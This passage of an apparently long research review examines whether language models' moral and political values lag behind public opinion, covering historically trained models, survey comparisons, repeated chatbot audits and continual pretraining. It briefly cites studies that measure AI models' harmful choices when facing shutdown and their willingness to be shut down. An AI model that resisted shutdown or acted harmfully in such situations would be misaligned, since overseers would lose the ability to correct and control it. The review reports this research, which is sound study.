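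Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's Talkie (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text. The text is all in English from before 1931 and includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The chat version learned from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, according to the project's page on the model library Hugging Face (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). Its developers then trained it further, using another language model to judge its answers. If that judge was a modern model, it may have rewarded modern attitudes along with clear replies.

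To check whether the historical models had knowledge from after their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues compiled 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured how improbable a description of each event was under each model. For the historical models, the descriptions became less probable from around the cutoff, while a modern Llama model showed no such change. They also asked the models to explain and date 1,744 of the events. The chat version of Talkie gave fully correct answers for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none after it. The figures for the better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions were 6.2% before and 0.1% after.

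TypewriterLM's low figure for later events is only weak evidence that later text was kept out, because the model also failed on nearly all the events it should have known. Some later text did get in, since TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this knowledge to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue. Talkie could name the American president of 1936. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test wouldn't detect social values from after 1913, which are harder to find than dates and names.

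There is still little evidence about the attitudes of such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained only on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This shows that such a model can reproduce the prejudices of its time, but it is a single sample, and the phrase itself makes a prejudiced continuation likely.

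In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring outdated values in these models. They needed moral questions for an experiment in which people talked to Talkie or GPT-5.5, so they rewrote twelve old survey questions as unfinished sentences, leaving the verdict blank. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support her, and others were about contraception, the death penalty and same-sex relations. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each question from each model and generally chose one that took the model's most common side. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie answered that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

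These are expressed values in the full sense, and they differ sharply from a modern model's. But the figure of ten out of twelve doesn't apply to moral questions in general, because the researchers chose contested subjects, some of them because opinion had moved so far. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers before the researchers changed the format to force a choice. The two models differ in size and training as well as in the age of their text.

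Yakura and colleagues also compared Talkie's answers with the oldest polls available, which Gallup conducted between 1936 and 1969. Talkie's answers matched the majority's on five of eight questions, while coin tosses would match four on average. They stress that the model does not show what people believed in 1930. Training on old text therefore seems to have moved Talkie's judgments far from today's, but not reliably close to public opinion in any particular year.

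Talkie's developers also trained a twin on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of compute, which allows a fairer comparison. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on questions whose correct answers come from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions asked for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. The test counted a model as correct if it gave the authentic passage a higher probability than the alternatives. Talkie was correct on 25% of these questions and its twin on 14%. On questions that involved filling a gap in a text, the figures were 40% and 18%. The two models differ in almost nothing but the period of their training text, so the period clearly matters. But a modern model gives old-fashioned prose a low probability whatever opinion it expresses,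 so style could account for much of the difference.

### Asking a modern model to write from the past

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so historians would much rather prompt an existing one to write as if it were 1913. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that this didn't work. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the dates and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, most often dated the continuations to the twenty-first century. Twenty example passages worked no better than one. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the period's style closely, but its continuations made less sense.

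Fine-tuning a modern model on about 2,000 passages from the period was enough to fool the dating model. Human experts were harder to fool. To test them, the researchers fine-tuned the model on answers about subjects that people understood differently at the time, including passages with the racial generalisations then common in descriptions of other continents. When asked to pick the authentic answer to each question from four options, the experts succeeded 56% of the time and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. An earlier attempt, in which experts judged each answer separately, had gone badly. The experts had difficulty deciding, among other things, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

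Newer models can largely match the style of a period. In *Chronologic*, a dating model usually places GPT-6's prose within about four years of the requested date. Current models still get the period's norms wrong, but now they do so by exaggerating whatever in its writing differs from today's conventions. Female characters, for example, become implausibly pious. When asked to write from a particular social standpoint, the best model scores about 72 on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

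These models were trained on a great deal of text from the period and still caricature its norms. An old model told to answer as people would today is at a greater disadvantage, because it was trained on nothing written since its cutoff.

### From decades to a few years

None of these experiments shows how quickly a model's values become outdated. In the experiment with novels, the share of female chief executives rose by 14 points over six decades. If the change was steady, that is somewhat more than half a point in two or three years, too little to detect with 50 completions per version. But norms don't always change steadily, and a model trained on a whole decade of text would average out a swing like the recent one on immigration. The models trained on century-old text are even less useful for estimating a rate. Talkie's views on interracial marriage show that a gap of ninety-five years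 matters, but a gap of two years might make no difference on that question and a large one on immigration.

Books and opinion polls also record different people's views. Most of the bestselling novelists were white, and more were men than women. TypewriterLM was trained mainly on text that a university library chose to keep. Published writing can also lag behind public opinion or be ahead of it. In *When More Data Is Not Enough*, researchers further trained BERT, an early language model, on English text from single decades between the 1910s and the 2010s, and compared the results with surveys of attitudes to gender. The model that best matched a survey wasn't always the one trained on text from the same period, so retraining a model on recent text may not keep it current.

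A more direct test would use models whose training text ends one year apart. Luo and colleagues mention several families of such models, with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024, which researchers built to keep hindsight from distorting financial forecasts. The largest have 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, and the models lack the post-training that shapes a chatbot's judgments. But asking each year's model the same moral questions would show how much two or three years of newer text changes the answers.

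## Released models compared with dated surveys and over time

Few people take advice from a model trained on text from before 1931. Researchers can't choose the training text of the models people do use, but they can compare those models' answers with surveys from known years. They can also ask a model the same questions over time and see what changes.

### Three waves of the World Values Survey

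The World Values Survey has questioned people in many countries about politics, religion and ethics since 1981, in rounds called waves. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) chose 75 opinion questions that appear in waves 5, 6 and 7. Wave 5 began in 2005, and the wave 7 data file dates from 2022. The researchers asked each model to give a percentage for every possible answer, then compared these with the percentages of survey respondents who chose each one.

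Their score, which they call alignment, is

alignment = average over all questions of [1 − *W* ÷ (*N* − 1)]

*N* is the number of possible answers to a question. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how large a share of the answers would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of percentages into the other. Some invented figures for a single question show how it works:

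| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Turning the model's row into the public's requires moving 10% of the answers from "strongly agree" to "agree", 20% from "agree" to "disagree", and 10% from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". Each move is one step, so *W* is 0.40. The largest possible *W* is 3, when every answer moves from one end of the scale to the other. Dividing *W* by *N* − 1 keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score here is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 3, or 0.87. On a longer list of questions from wave 7, GPT-5 averaged 0.86 across 66 countries.

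Liu and colleagues report how two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with each survey wave. Both matched wave 7 best, and their scores varied least from country to country in that wave. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because people living today rate answers during post-training, and because smartphones and social media have left far more text from recent years than from earlier ones.

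This is evidence against the strong claim that the two models' values are stuck in the 2000s. Bender and colleagues expected older text to outweigh newer text in a model's training data. If that effect had dominated, the models should have resembled the public of wave 5 or 6 more than that of wave 7, but they didn't.

The result can't show whether a model goes out of date after its release, mainly because the last wave is too old. The study used a DeepSeek-R1 version from May 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025, about three years after the wave 7 file. A model with values from 2022 would match wave 7 best, but so might a model that was fully up to date in 2025, because there was no later wave to tell them apart. On any question where opinion has moved since 2022, a close match with wave 7 would be a sign that the model is out of date.

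The choice of countries also limits the result. DeepSeek-R1 matched most countries less well than a simple average of all countries' answers did, so Liu and colleagues compared the waves only in countries where a model's score came within 0.02 of that average's score. Egypt, Libya and Myanmar were among the poor matches. The scores used for this selection apparently came from wave 7. This may have biased the comparison toward that wave, because a country that fits well in one wave partly by chance will tend to fit less well in the others.

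Each model was also tested against the survey only once. A second test of GPT-5 against a 2026 survey would have shown whether the gap had grown. Liu and colleagues did test older models, including a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, but they don't report which wave those models matched best. If older models had matched older waves, that would have suggested that training dates matter.

Even with a newer survey, an average over 75 questions would hide most of the shifts in opinion that can leave a model outdated. For example, the share of Americans who want less immigration fell by 26 points. Gallup's question has three answers, so if all 26 points moved to the adjacent answer, the score of a model that had matched the public perfectly would drop by 0.13 on that question, but by less than 0.002 on the average. The Wasserstein distance also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is behind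 the public or ahead of it.

Liu and colleagues treat the percentages as the model's own opinions, but a model that writes "31%" beside an answer may instead be estimating how people would respond. This could explain why GPT-5 matched the world's respondents better than GPT-3.5 did, even though Kirgis found that more capable models were further from Americans' moral views. Most of the models Kirgis tested gave more weight than the Americans did to the concerns that liberals stress, and less to those that conservatives stress. A newer model could well describe the public's views more accurately while its own moral judgments differ more from them. Kirgis calls the findings preliminary, however, because they come from few questions and few answers per model.

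### The same questions, asked again

*Changing Tunes* (2026) followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. The researchers wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation, and asked the models the same questions every week. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right. The drift varied in size by topic and model and often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

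*Changing Tunes* places answers on a left-right scale, which shows the direction in which a model moved but not whether the public moved the same way. A model that drifts to the right may not be getting closer to public opinion. One that became more restrictive on immigration between the summers of 2024 and 2025, for example, would have been moving away from Americans as a whole.

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compared answers from successive OpenAI models rather than from successive weeks. They collected 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated identifiers, the full names that providers give to particular snapshots. The newer models leaned less to the left, but their answers to personality tests still had a progressive profile.

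The same group had already found a small shift in that direction. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave two of the models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores people from −10 to +10 on an economic axis, where negative means left-wing, and a social axis, where negative means libertarian. Economically, GPT-3.5 came out at −6.59 and GPT-4 at −5.40. Their social scores were −6.07 and −4.73. Weber and colleagues considered the difference negligible.

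Scores of this kind depend heavily on the test. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites an audit in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Timoneda's own experiment shows that a model's average position can barely change while its political behaviour does. In scripted conversations, users revealed their politics in small talk, then asked about a subject such as abortion and pressed twice for a direct answer. xAI's Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users. The later Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives, though its average position on the issue had hardly moved.

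An audit using questions that included no information about the user would have missed this change. The change is also hard to describe as the model's values ageing or catching up with public opinion. The developer had released a version that treated some users differently, and nothing suggests that American public opinion had changed on how a chatbot should talk to liberals.

### An unchanged name with changed behaviour

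These comparisons assume that a model's name always refers to the same thing, which is often untrue for a chatbot on a company's website. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used ordinary chat pages to question five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Three were versions of Claude (Sonnet 5, and Opus 5 at two levels of effort), and the others came from Google and the French company Mistral. Each scored 40 actions of recent American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

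Vasilyev also asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff every day. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered the end of August 2026, and its judgments differed on those days:

| Sonnet 5, daily averages | 23 days reporting January | 6 days reporting August |
|---|---|---|
| Length of comments | 71.0 characters | 82.5 characters |
| Benefit of the reforms (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.41 |
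| Expert disagreement about the reforms (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.49 |
| Presidential actions scored as zero | 2.1% | 4.6% |

Fewer than one in 2,000 random regroupings of the days would produce differences as large as those in the first three rows. The timing is even more persuasive. On 22 September, in the middle of the episode, Sonnet 5 went back to reporting January for one day. The length of its comments and its ratings of expert disagreement also returned to normal that day, then changed again the next.

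The evidence doesn't support treating this as a natural experiment on seven months of newer text, because a model's statement about its own cutoff is unreliable. Vasilyev concludes only that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. That version could have differed from the usual one in its post-training or instructions as well as its training text. The change also didn't resemble an update of values, since the scores for presidential actions, the most political part of the test, moved very little apart from the extra zeros.

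Two other changes did not involve the cutoff. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions nearly tripled in length, and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. Its verdicts became milder and much closer to those of the other chatbots. Users would have noticed little change beyond a renamed button. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 was markedly more neutral at both settings. At the higher setting, the share of presidential actions scored as zero rose to 14%. The shift ended on release day, and Opus 5's stated cutoff stayed the same throughout.

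Apart from such episodes, the judgments were steady. Excluding Mistral, answers given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers given on consecutive days. Answers from different companies' chatbots on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The chatbots could search the web in the last weeks before the midterm elections, yet a month of heated news evidently had little effect on their judgments. However, the prompt asked them to judge the actions' effects over fifty years, and a month is short by comparison.

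According to Fortune (2025), researchers at MIT put 12,000 questions about the US presidential election to a dozen models almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers. Vasilyev notes that they found both gradual drift and sudden changes in the answers, and that only some of the sudden changes matched a known update. Most of the analysis in their paper, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), pools the answers from all dates. The paper leaves open whether changes over time could reveal which outside sources the models with web access were using.

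Programmers who want a stable model can request a dated snapshot instead of using a chat page, but this didn't guarantee the same behaviour in Facchini's audit of investment decisions. The only model still available after a year was gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, whose name includes the snapshot date. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. The prompts all described the same start-up and varied only the founder's name and university.

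In 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. A year later the difference was €12,966. Founders with French names received more than white Americans in 2025, but this advantage was gone a year later. The penalties for having studied in Britain or China shrank by more than half. Together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005).

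No single effect passes the strictest statistical test, which allows for the small number of founders' names and the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is better evidence than any one figure. Facchini also repeated the test five weeks after the second round and detected no change. For four of the nine effects, including the elite premium, the change over a year was at least four times the change over those five weeks. For three others, the two changes were similar in size, so the yearly changes may only reflect the model's ordinary variation.

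Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the model behind the name or kept the same weights and changed something around them, such as safety filters, default settings or hardware. The 2025 records also don't include the model name that the server reported. A preference for Harvard graduates isn't a moral view in the sense used here, although the same changes could affect moral answers.

Measuring value staleness assumes that the model stays the same while the public's values change. If someone tests a closed model in 2025 and again in 2027 and finds it further from the public's values, part of the difference could come from the provider's changes to the service. A researcher who wants a fixed model needs to run an open-weight one on their own machine and keep the surrounding software fixed as well.

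### A toxicity score that changed its standard

The tool that scores the answers can change too. Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered Perspective API, a free service that rates a text from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", roughly whether it is rude enough to make people leave a discussion. Researchers have used it to grade language models and to filter their training text. The service needed retraining because slurs and coded language change, but *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a record of changes.

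In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took a widely used collection of prompts with Perspective scores from 2020 and rescored it in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed. Rescoring the stored outputs of 37 language models moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place in a public ranking. Anyone who compared a new model's score with one from 2020 could have mistaken a change in the scoring standard for an improvement in the model.

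The fall doesn't show that people had become more tolerant of rudeness. An early version of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and correcting such errors also lowers scores. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to keep a fixed set of control texts and to rescore every model whenever the control scores change. Rescoring will become impossible when Perspective closes, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* schedules for 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but nobody will be able to check the older scores or produce new ones on the same scale.

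### Public opinion or a developer's release

None of the repeated audits surveyed the public alongside the models, so they offer only indirect evidence of whether a model's answers followed public opinion. Most of that evidence suggests that the answers shifted because developers changed the models. The drift in *Changing Tunes* often came with new versions, and the changes Vasilyev found began and ended from one day to the next, while a nation's opinions change more gradually.

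Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, report similar jumps in data from AI Watchman, their project that queries models about hundreds of social issues every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion than usual, but its refusals were back to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler think such changes may reflect decisions inside a company, but say their data can't prove it.

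Developers' stated aims would also move answers in the direction the audits found. Metaxa and Engler quote Anthropic's goal of "political even-handedness" and OpenAI's position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". A company that pursues such a goal will make a left-leaning model lean less to the left and teach it to hedge, whatever the public thinks that year. Post-training can do this without newer web text. In the experiments of *Value Drifts* (2025), post-training shifted models' stances on abortion and several other subjects.

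Still, a shift that arrives with a release may have come from the public after all. A new version often brings newer training text and more recent human ratings along with the developer's latest decisions, and these could carry a change of opinion into the model. The date of a shift can't separate the two explanations. It helps more to look at the questions on which the answers changed, because the explanations predict different patterns:

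| Public opinion between two dates | New version that follows the public | New version that the developer made more neutral | Old snapshot, kept unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved left | Moves left | Takes sides less often | Same answers, different gap |
| Moved right | Moves right | Takes sides less often | Same answers, different gap |
| Did not move | Does not move | Takes sides less often | Same answers, same gap |

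A study could therefore choose some questions on which a good survey has found public opinion moving in each direction, and others on which it has found no movement. It would ask successive versions of a model these questions around the dates of the survey, using the survey's wording. The questions with no movement are essential, because if the model's answers change on those too, something other than public opinion is probably causing the changes. The model should give its own answer and, separately, estimate what the public thinks, so that better knowledge of the polls isn't mistaken for a change of judgment.

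Public opinion and a model's answers could also shift together because the same event affected both. If a court ruling changes the law on abortion, people may reconsider their views while a developer tightens its rules for the topic. Surveys and audits at several dates would help separate the effect of a new rule from that of newer training text, since the rule should change the model's answers at once and the text only when the training cutoff next changes.

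Some released models already allow part of this comparison. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 share a cutoff, so differences between their answers are unlikely to come from newer web text. Opus 4.6 has a cutoff five months earlier. If answers changed more between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 than among the three later models, and in the same direction as public opinion, newer text would be a plausible cause. This evidence would be only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways and five months is a short interval. The comparison is possible only while Anthropic still offers the models.

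An open-weight model on the researchers' own machine would serve as a control, much like the fixed texts that Pozzobon and colleagues recommend. Its answers shouldn't change, so any apparent change would come from the questions, the software or the scoring. Web search has to be off, or an old model could read the latest poll. The questions also have to stay in the same language. When Liu and colleagues questioned GPT-5 in Chinese rather than English, its match with Chinese respondents rose from 0.835 to 0.860.

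*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with several years of surveys of computer security staff, some conducted after the models were trained. The comparison includes GPT-3.5, whose training data end in 2021, and none of the models has web access. The questions concern working practices rather than morals, but the same method would work with any survey that repeats its questions, including Gallup's on immigration.

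A study of this kind must also measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this by drawing two sets of answers from the same model and checking that the difference between them is close to zero. He then gives the model further training of known strength to see how small a change the test can detect. Where the test detects no change, he reports how large a change it could have missed. A preliminary run also showed that averages can hide changes in individual traits. The overall score across seven traits stayed within the noise, although two of the traits had shifted by about 16 and 18 points.

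Kaplan tested small open models for traits such as willingness to be shut down, not for their politics, so his figures are only a rough guide. With 30 questions on one trait, each worded six ways, he could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and of 6 to 11 points in less consistent models. If moral questions behave similarly, a test of that size could identify a model whose answers didn't reflect a swing like the one on immigration, if all 30 questions were about that issue. It probably couldn't detect a change of one or two points.

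## Continual pretraining on newer text

The obvious way to update a model whose values have fallen behind the public's is to train it on newer text. Training a replacement from scratch is expensive, but a developer can instead resume text-prediction training on an existing model, which researchers call *continual pretraining*. Recent studies show that this works reasonably well for facts. It is much less certain that it also updates a model's moral judgments, because hardly anyone has tested this.

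### How an update works

The developer starts with a trained model, usually the version from before post-training, and gathers text from after the model's training cutoff. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves a large sample of the public web about once a month.

The next step is to remove duplicates, so that a page with a hundred copies doesn't count a hundred times. Most pages in a new crawl also appeared in earlier ones. Researchers often remove duplicates only within each crawl, because discarding every page that resembles an earlier one would also discard old pages on which somebody has changed a few important sentences.

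The model then resumes predicting text, as in its original pretraining. The *learning rate* sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. If it is too low, the model learns little from the new text, and if it is too high, the model loses much of what it learned before.

This loss of earlier knowledge and abilities is called *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because the same weights contribute to many facts and skills, so an adjustment that helps the model predict this month's news can make it worse at predicting a chemistry textbook. Further training won't correct this unless it includes the textbook again.

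*Replay* reduces forgetting by mixing older text into the new. When an adjustment has made the textbook harder to predict, the next batch that includes the textbook pushes the weights back. The drawback is that every old token takes the place of a new one. Suppose a share α of each update comes from the newest month, and the *t* − 1 earlier months divide the rest equally. Each earlier month then supplies

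(1 − α) ÷ (*t* − 1)

of the tokens. In the hundredth month, with α at one half, the newest month supplies 50% of the text and each earlier month about 0.5%. With α at 1/*t*, every month supplies 1%.

After the update, the developer tests the model on both old and new material, since it can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### Eleven years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tried continual pretraining on 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, then updated it 113 times with about 3 billion tokens each time. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on text from all the crawls up to its cutoff.

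The researchers compared several update schedules. The simplest returned the learning rate to the same peak every month, while another lowered the peak over the years. Some runs added replay. The table gives each method's average perplexity relative to that of a model trained from scratch on all 114 crawls. Lower figures are better.

| Method | Text from before the latest update | Text from the same month | Text from later months |
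|---|---|---|---|
| New text only, same peak every month | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| New text only, falling peak | +6.0% | −0.2% | +16.0% |
| Half replay, falling peak | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Equal shares of every month, same peak | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Seven models trained from scratch | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Without replay, the model was best on current text but forgot older text. When half its training data was replayed older text and the peak learning rate fell over time, it nearly matched the retrained models on older text and beat them on current text. It used 440 billion training tokens, while the seven retrained models together used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many. But by the end it had trained on twice as many tokens as the last of those seven. When Li and colleagues gave both approaches the same number of tokens, continual pretraining fell somewhat short of retraining.

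Li and colleagues also tried two methods that penalise large departures from the earlier model. These prevented much less forgetting than replay did.

Replay helped the model predict answers on a mathematics forum and the documentation of NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995. It made predictions worse on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a library released in 2016. When half the training text was replayed, perplexity on current documentation was 3% lower for NumPy and 3% higher for PyTorch than with new text alone. When every month made up an equal share of the training text, perplexity for PyTorch was 13% higher than with new text alone, because much of the replayed text was written before PyTorch existed.

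A norm that changed two years ago may be more like PyTorch than NumPy. If so, a developer who used a lot of replay to protect a model's general abilities would also make the model slower to learn the new norm. Li and colleagues didn't test norms, so this is only an analogy.

### Six released models and the news

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open-weight models from other developers. The new text came from web crawls between March 2024 and June 2025, starting in August 2024 for Gemma, which had a later cutoff. A filter kept only pages judged useful for learning about a subject. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news about events before and after each model's cutoff. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with a measure that prevents a model from doing well by always giving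 the same answer.

| Model | Parameters | Original training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Change on news after cutoff | Change on news before cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 7.3 billion | 4.05 trillion | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 15 trillion | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 1.5 billion | 4.05 trillion | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
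| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 9 trillion | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 9 trillion | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The largest model gained much less than the smallest, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, the models with fewer original training tokens per parameter gained more, perhaps because heavily trained models have less room to change. But with only six models, this pattern could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.16). Repeating a run moved scores by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table may be noise.

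The models showed almost no forgetting on average. Four of the six improved on older news, and every model's average over thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting point. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each new crawl had not appeared in earlier ones, and Öncel and colleagues think this overlap limited forgetting by acting as replay of older data.

Many individual answers changed in both directions, and these changes partly cancel out in the averages. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo2-7B corrected 25% of its answers but got 13% wrong that it had previously got right. Across all the versions the researchers trained, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, because OLMo2-7B was originally right on only 54% of such questions.

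The gains may not all come from new facts. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their training text ended. Five of the six models improved on these too, and the average gain was about two thirds of that on the earlier questions about news after the cutoff. No model could have learned about these events from the updates, so the updates must also have provided useful background or made the models better at this kind of question.

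This evidence suggests that routine updates are feasible. When the researchers updated Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds of six months each, it did as well on the latest news as after one large update, and no worse than the original on older news. The gains largely survived in the two models that they also post-trained. A newly learned value might not survive as well, since the model in *Helpfulness Hurts* lost much of its compassion for animals during helpfulness training.

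### A small share of text with a large effect

The larger of the two text collections used by Öncel and colleagues had 40 billion tokens from about sixteen months, or 30 billion per year. Llama 3.1 8B was originally trained on 15 trillion. A year of new text would therefore make up

30 billion ÷ (15,000 billion + 30 billion) ≈ 0.2%

of the model's training history, or one token in 500. Very little of that concerns politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified documents from four pretraining collections and found that 5.4% on average leaned left or right. At that rate, a year's new political text would be about one token in 9,000.

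Continual pretraining can work with relatively little new text because a model learns little from text it already predicts well and more from text it predicts poorly. The new text also comes last, so nothing overwrites it until post-training. OLMo2-7B's update used 6 billion tokens, only 0.15% of its original training, and changed 38% of its answers to the true-or-false questions about later events.

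The content of the text also matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that included about 1% machine-written documents about AI systems. The models then chose between acceptable and harmful actions in situations such as an impending shutdown. Documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9%, while the same share of documents about badly behaved ones raised them only to 51%. Adding the documents about well-behaved systems only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. After post-training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents still made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

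Tice and colleagues tested the effect of a small amount of text under favourable conditions. They had thousands of documents written for each situation in the main test, all supporting the same choice. Web text about a changing norm is scattered and often contradictory.

### Opinions before and after an update

Neither Li and colleagues nor Öncel and colleagues asked their models for a moral or political judgment. There is some reason to think newer text could change such judgments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn from text prediction alone to distinguish moral concerns such as care and fairness, and that post-training then modifies what they have learned.

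Two older studies compared opinions before and after further training, though with models far smaller than today's chatbots. In the more encouraging one, *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. Each version then filled in blanks in survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". The researchers compared its answers with those of Americans who got most of their news from the same outlet. The correlation was 0.27 for the original BERT and 0.46 after training on the news.

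Newer text therefore brought the model's answers closer to current opinion, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The original BERT was trained on no text about the pandemic, so the newer text didn't have to replace an older view. Each version was also compared only with the audience of the outlet it was trained on, whereas a general chatbot serves people who may read any of these outlets or none.

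In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news and Reddit posts sorted into left, centre and right, then scored them on the Political Compass. The models generally moved in the direction of their new text, though most shifts were small. The researchers also trained separate versions on text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases the later text left the model further from the political centre, so training on newer text doesn't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to what most people think.

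The models that Öncel and colleagues trained could provide a better test. Their new text runs from summer 2024 to summer 2025, when Americans' support for cutting immigration fell sharply, and they trained a separate version of Llama 3.2 3B for each half-year. Researchers could give those versions identical post-training and then ask them Gallup's question to see whether their answers changed as the public's did.

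### Whose views newer text contains

An opinion poll tries to count every adult equally, but text prediction gives more weight to people who write more. Ceron and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pretraining collections they examined, and a higher ratio in post-training data. Across eight policy areas, the balance of opinion in the documents had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' answers. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' views on US Supreme Court cases with surveys and pretraining text, and Ceron and colleagues cite it as finding a similarly strong link to the text.

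These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing the text would change the answers. But if the text is the cause, an update will move a model's answers toward the views of people who write on the web, whether or not the public's views have moved the same way.

A new crawl also misses many of the sites where people argue about norms. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a study of web pages notes that Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites that require payment or a login, which would include many newspapers and much of social media. The filter that Öncel and colleagues used removes still more, because it favours educational pages. This is sensible for teaching facts, but it could easily discard an angry personal essay that shows how attitudes are changing.

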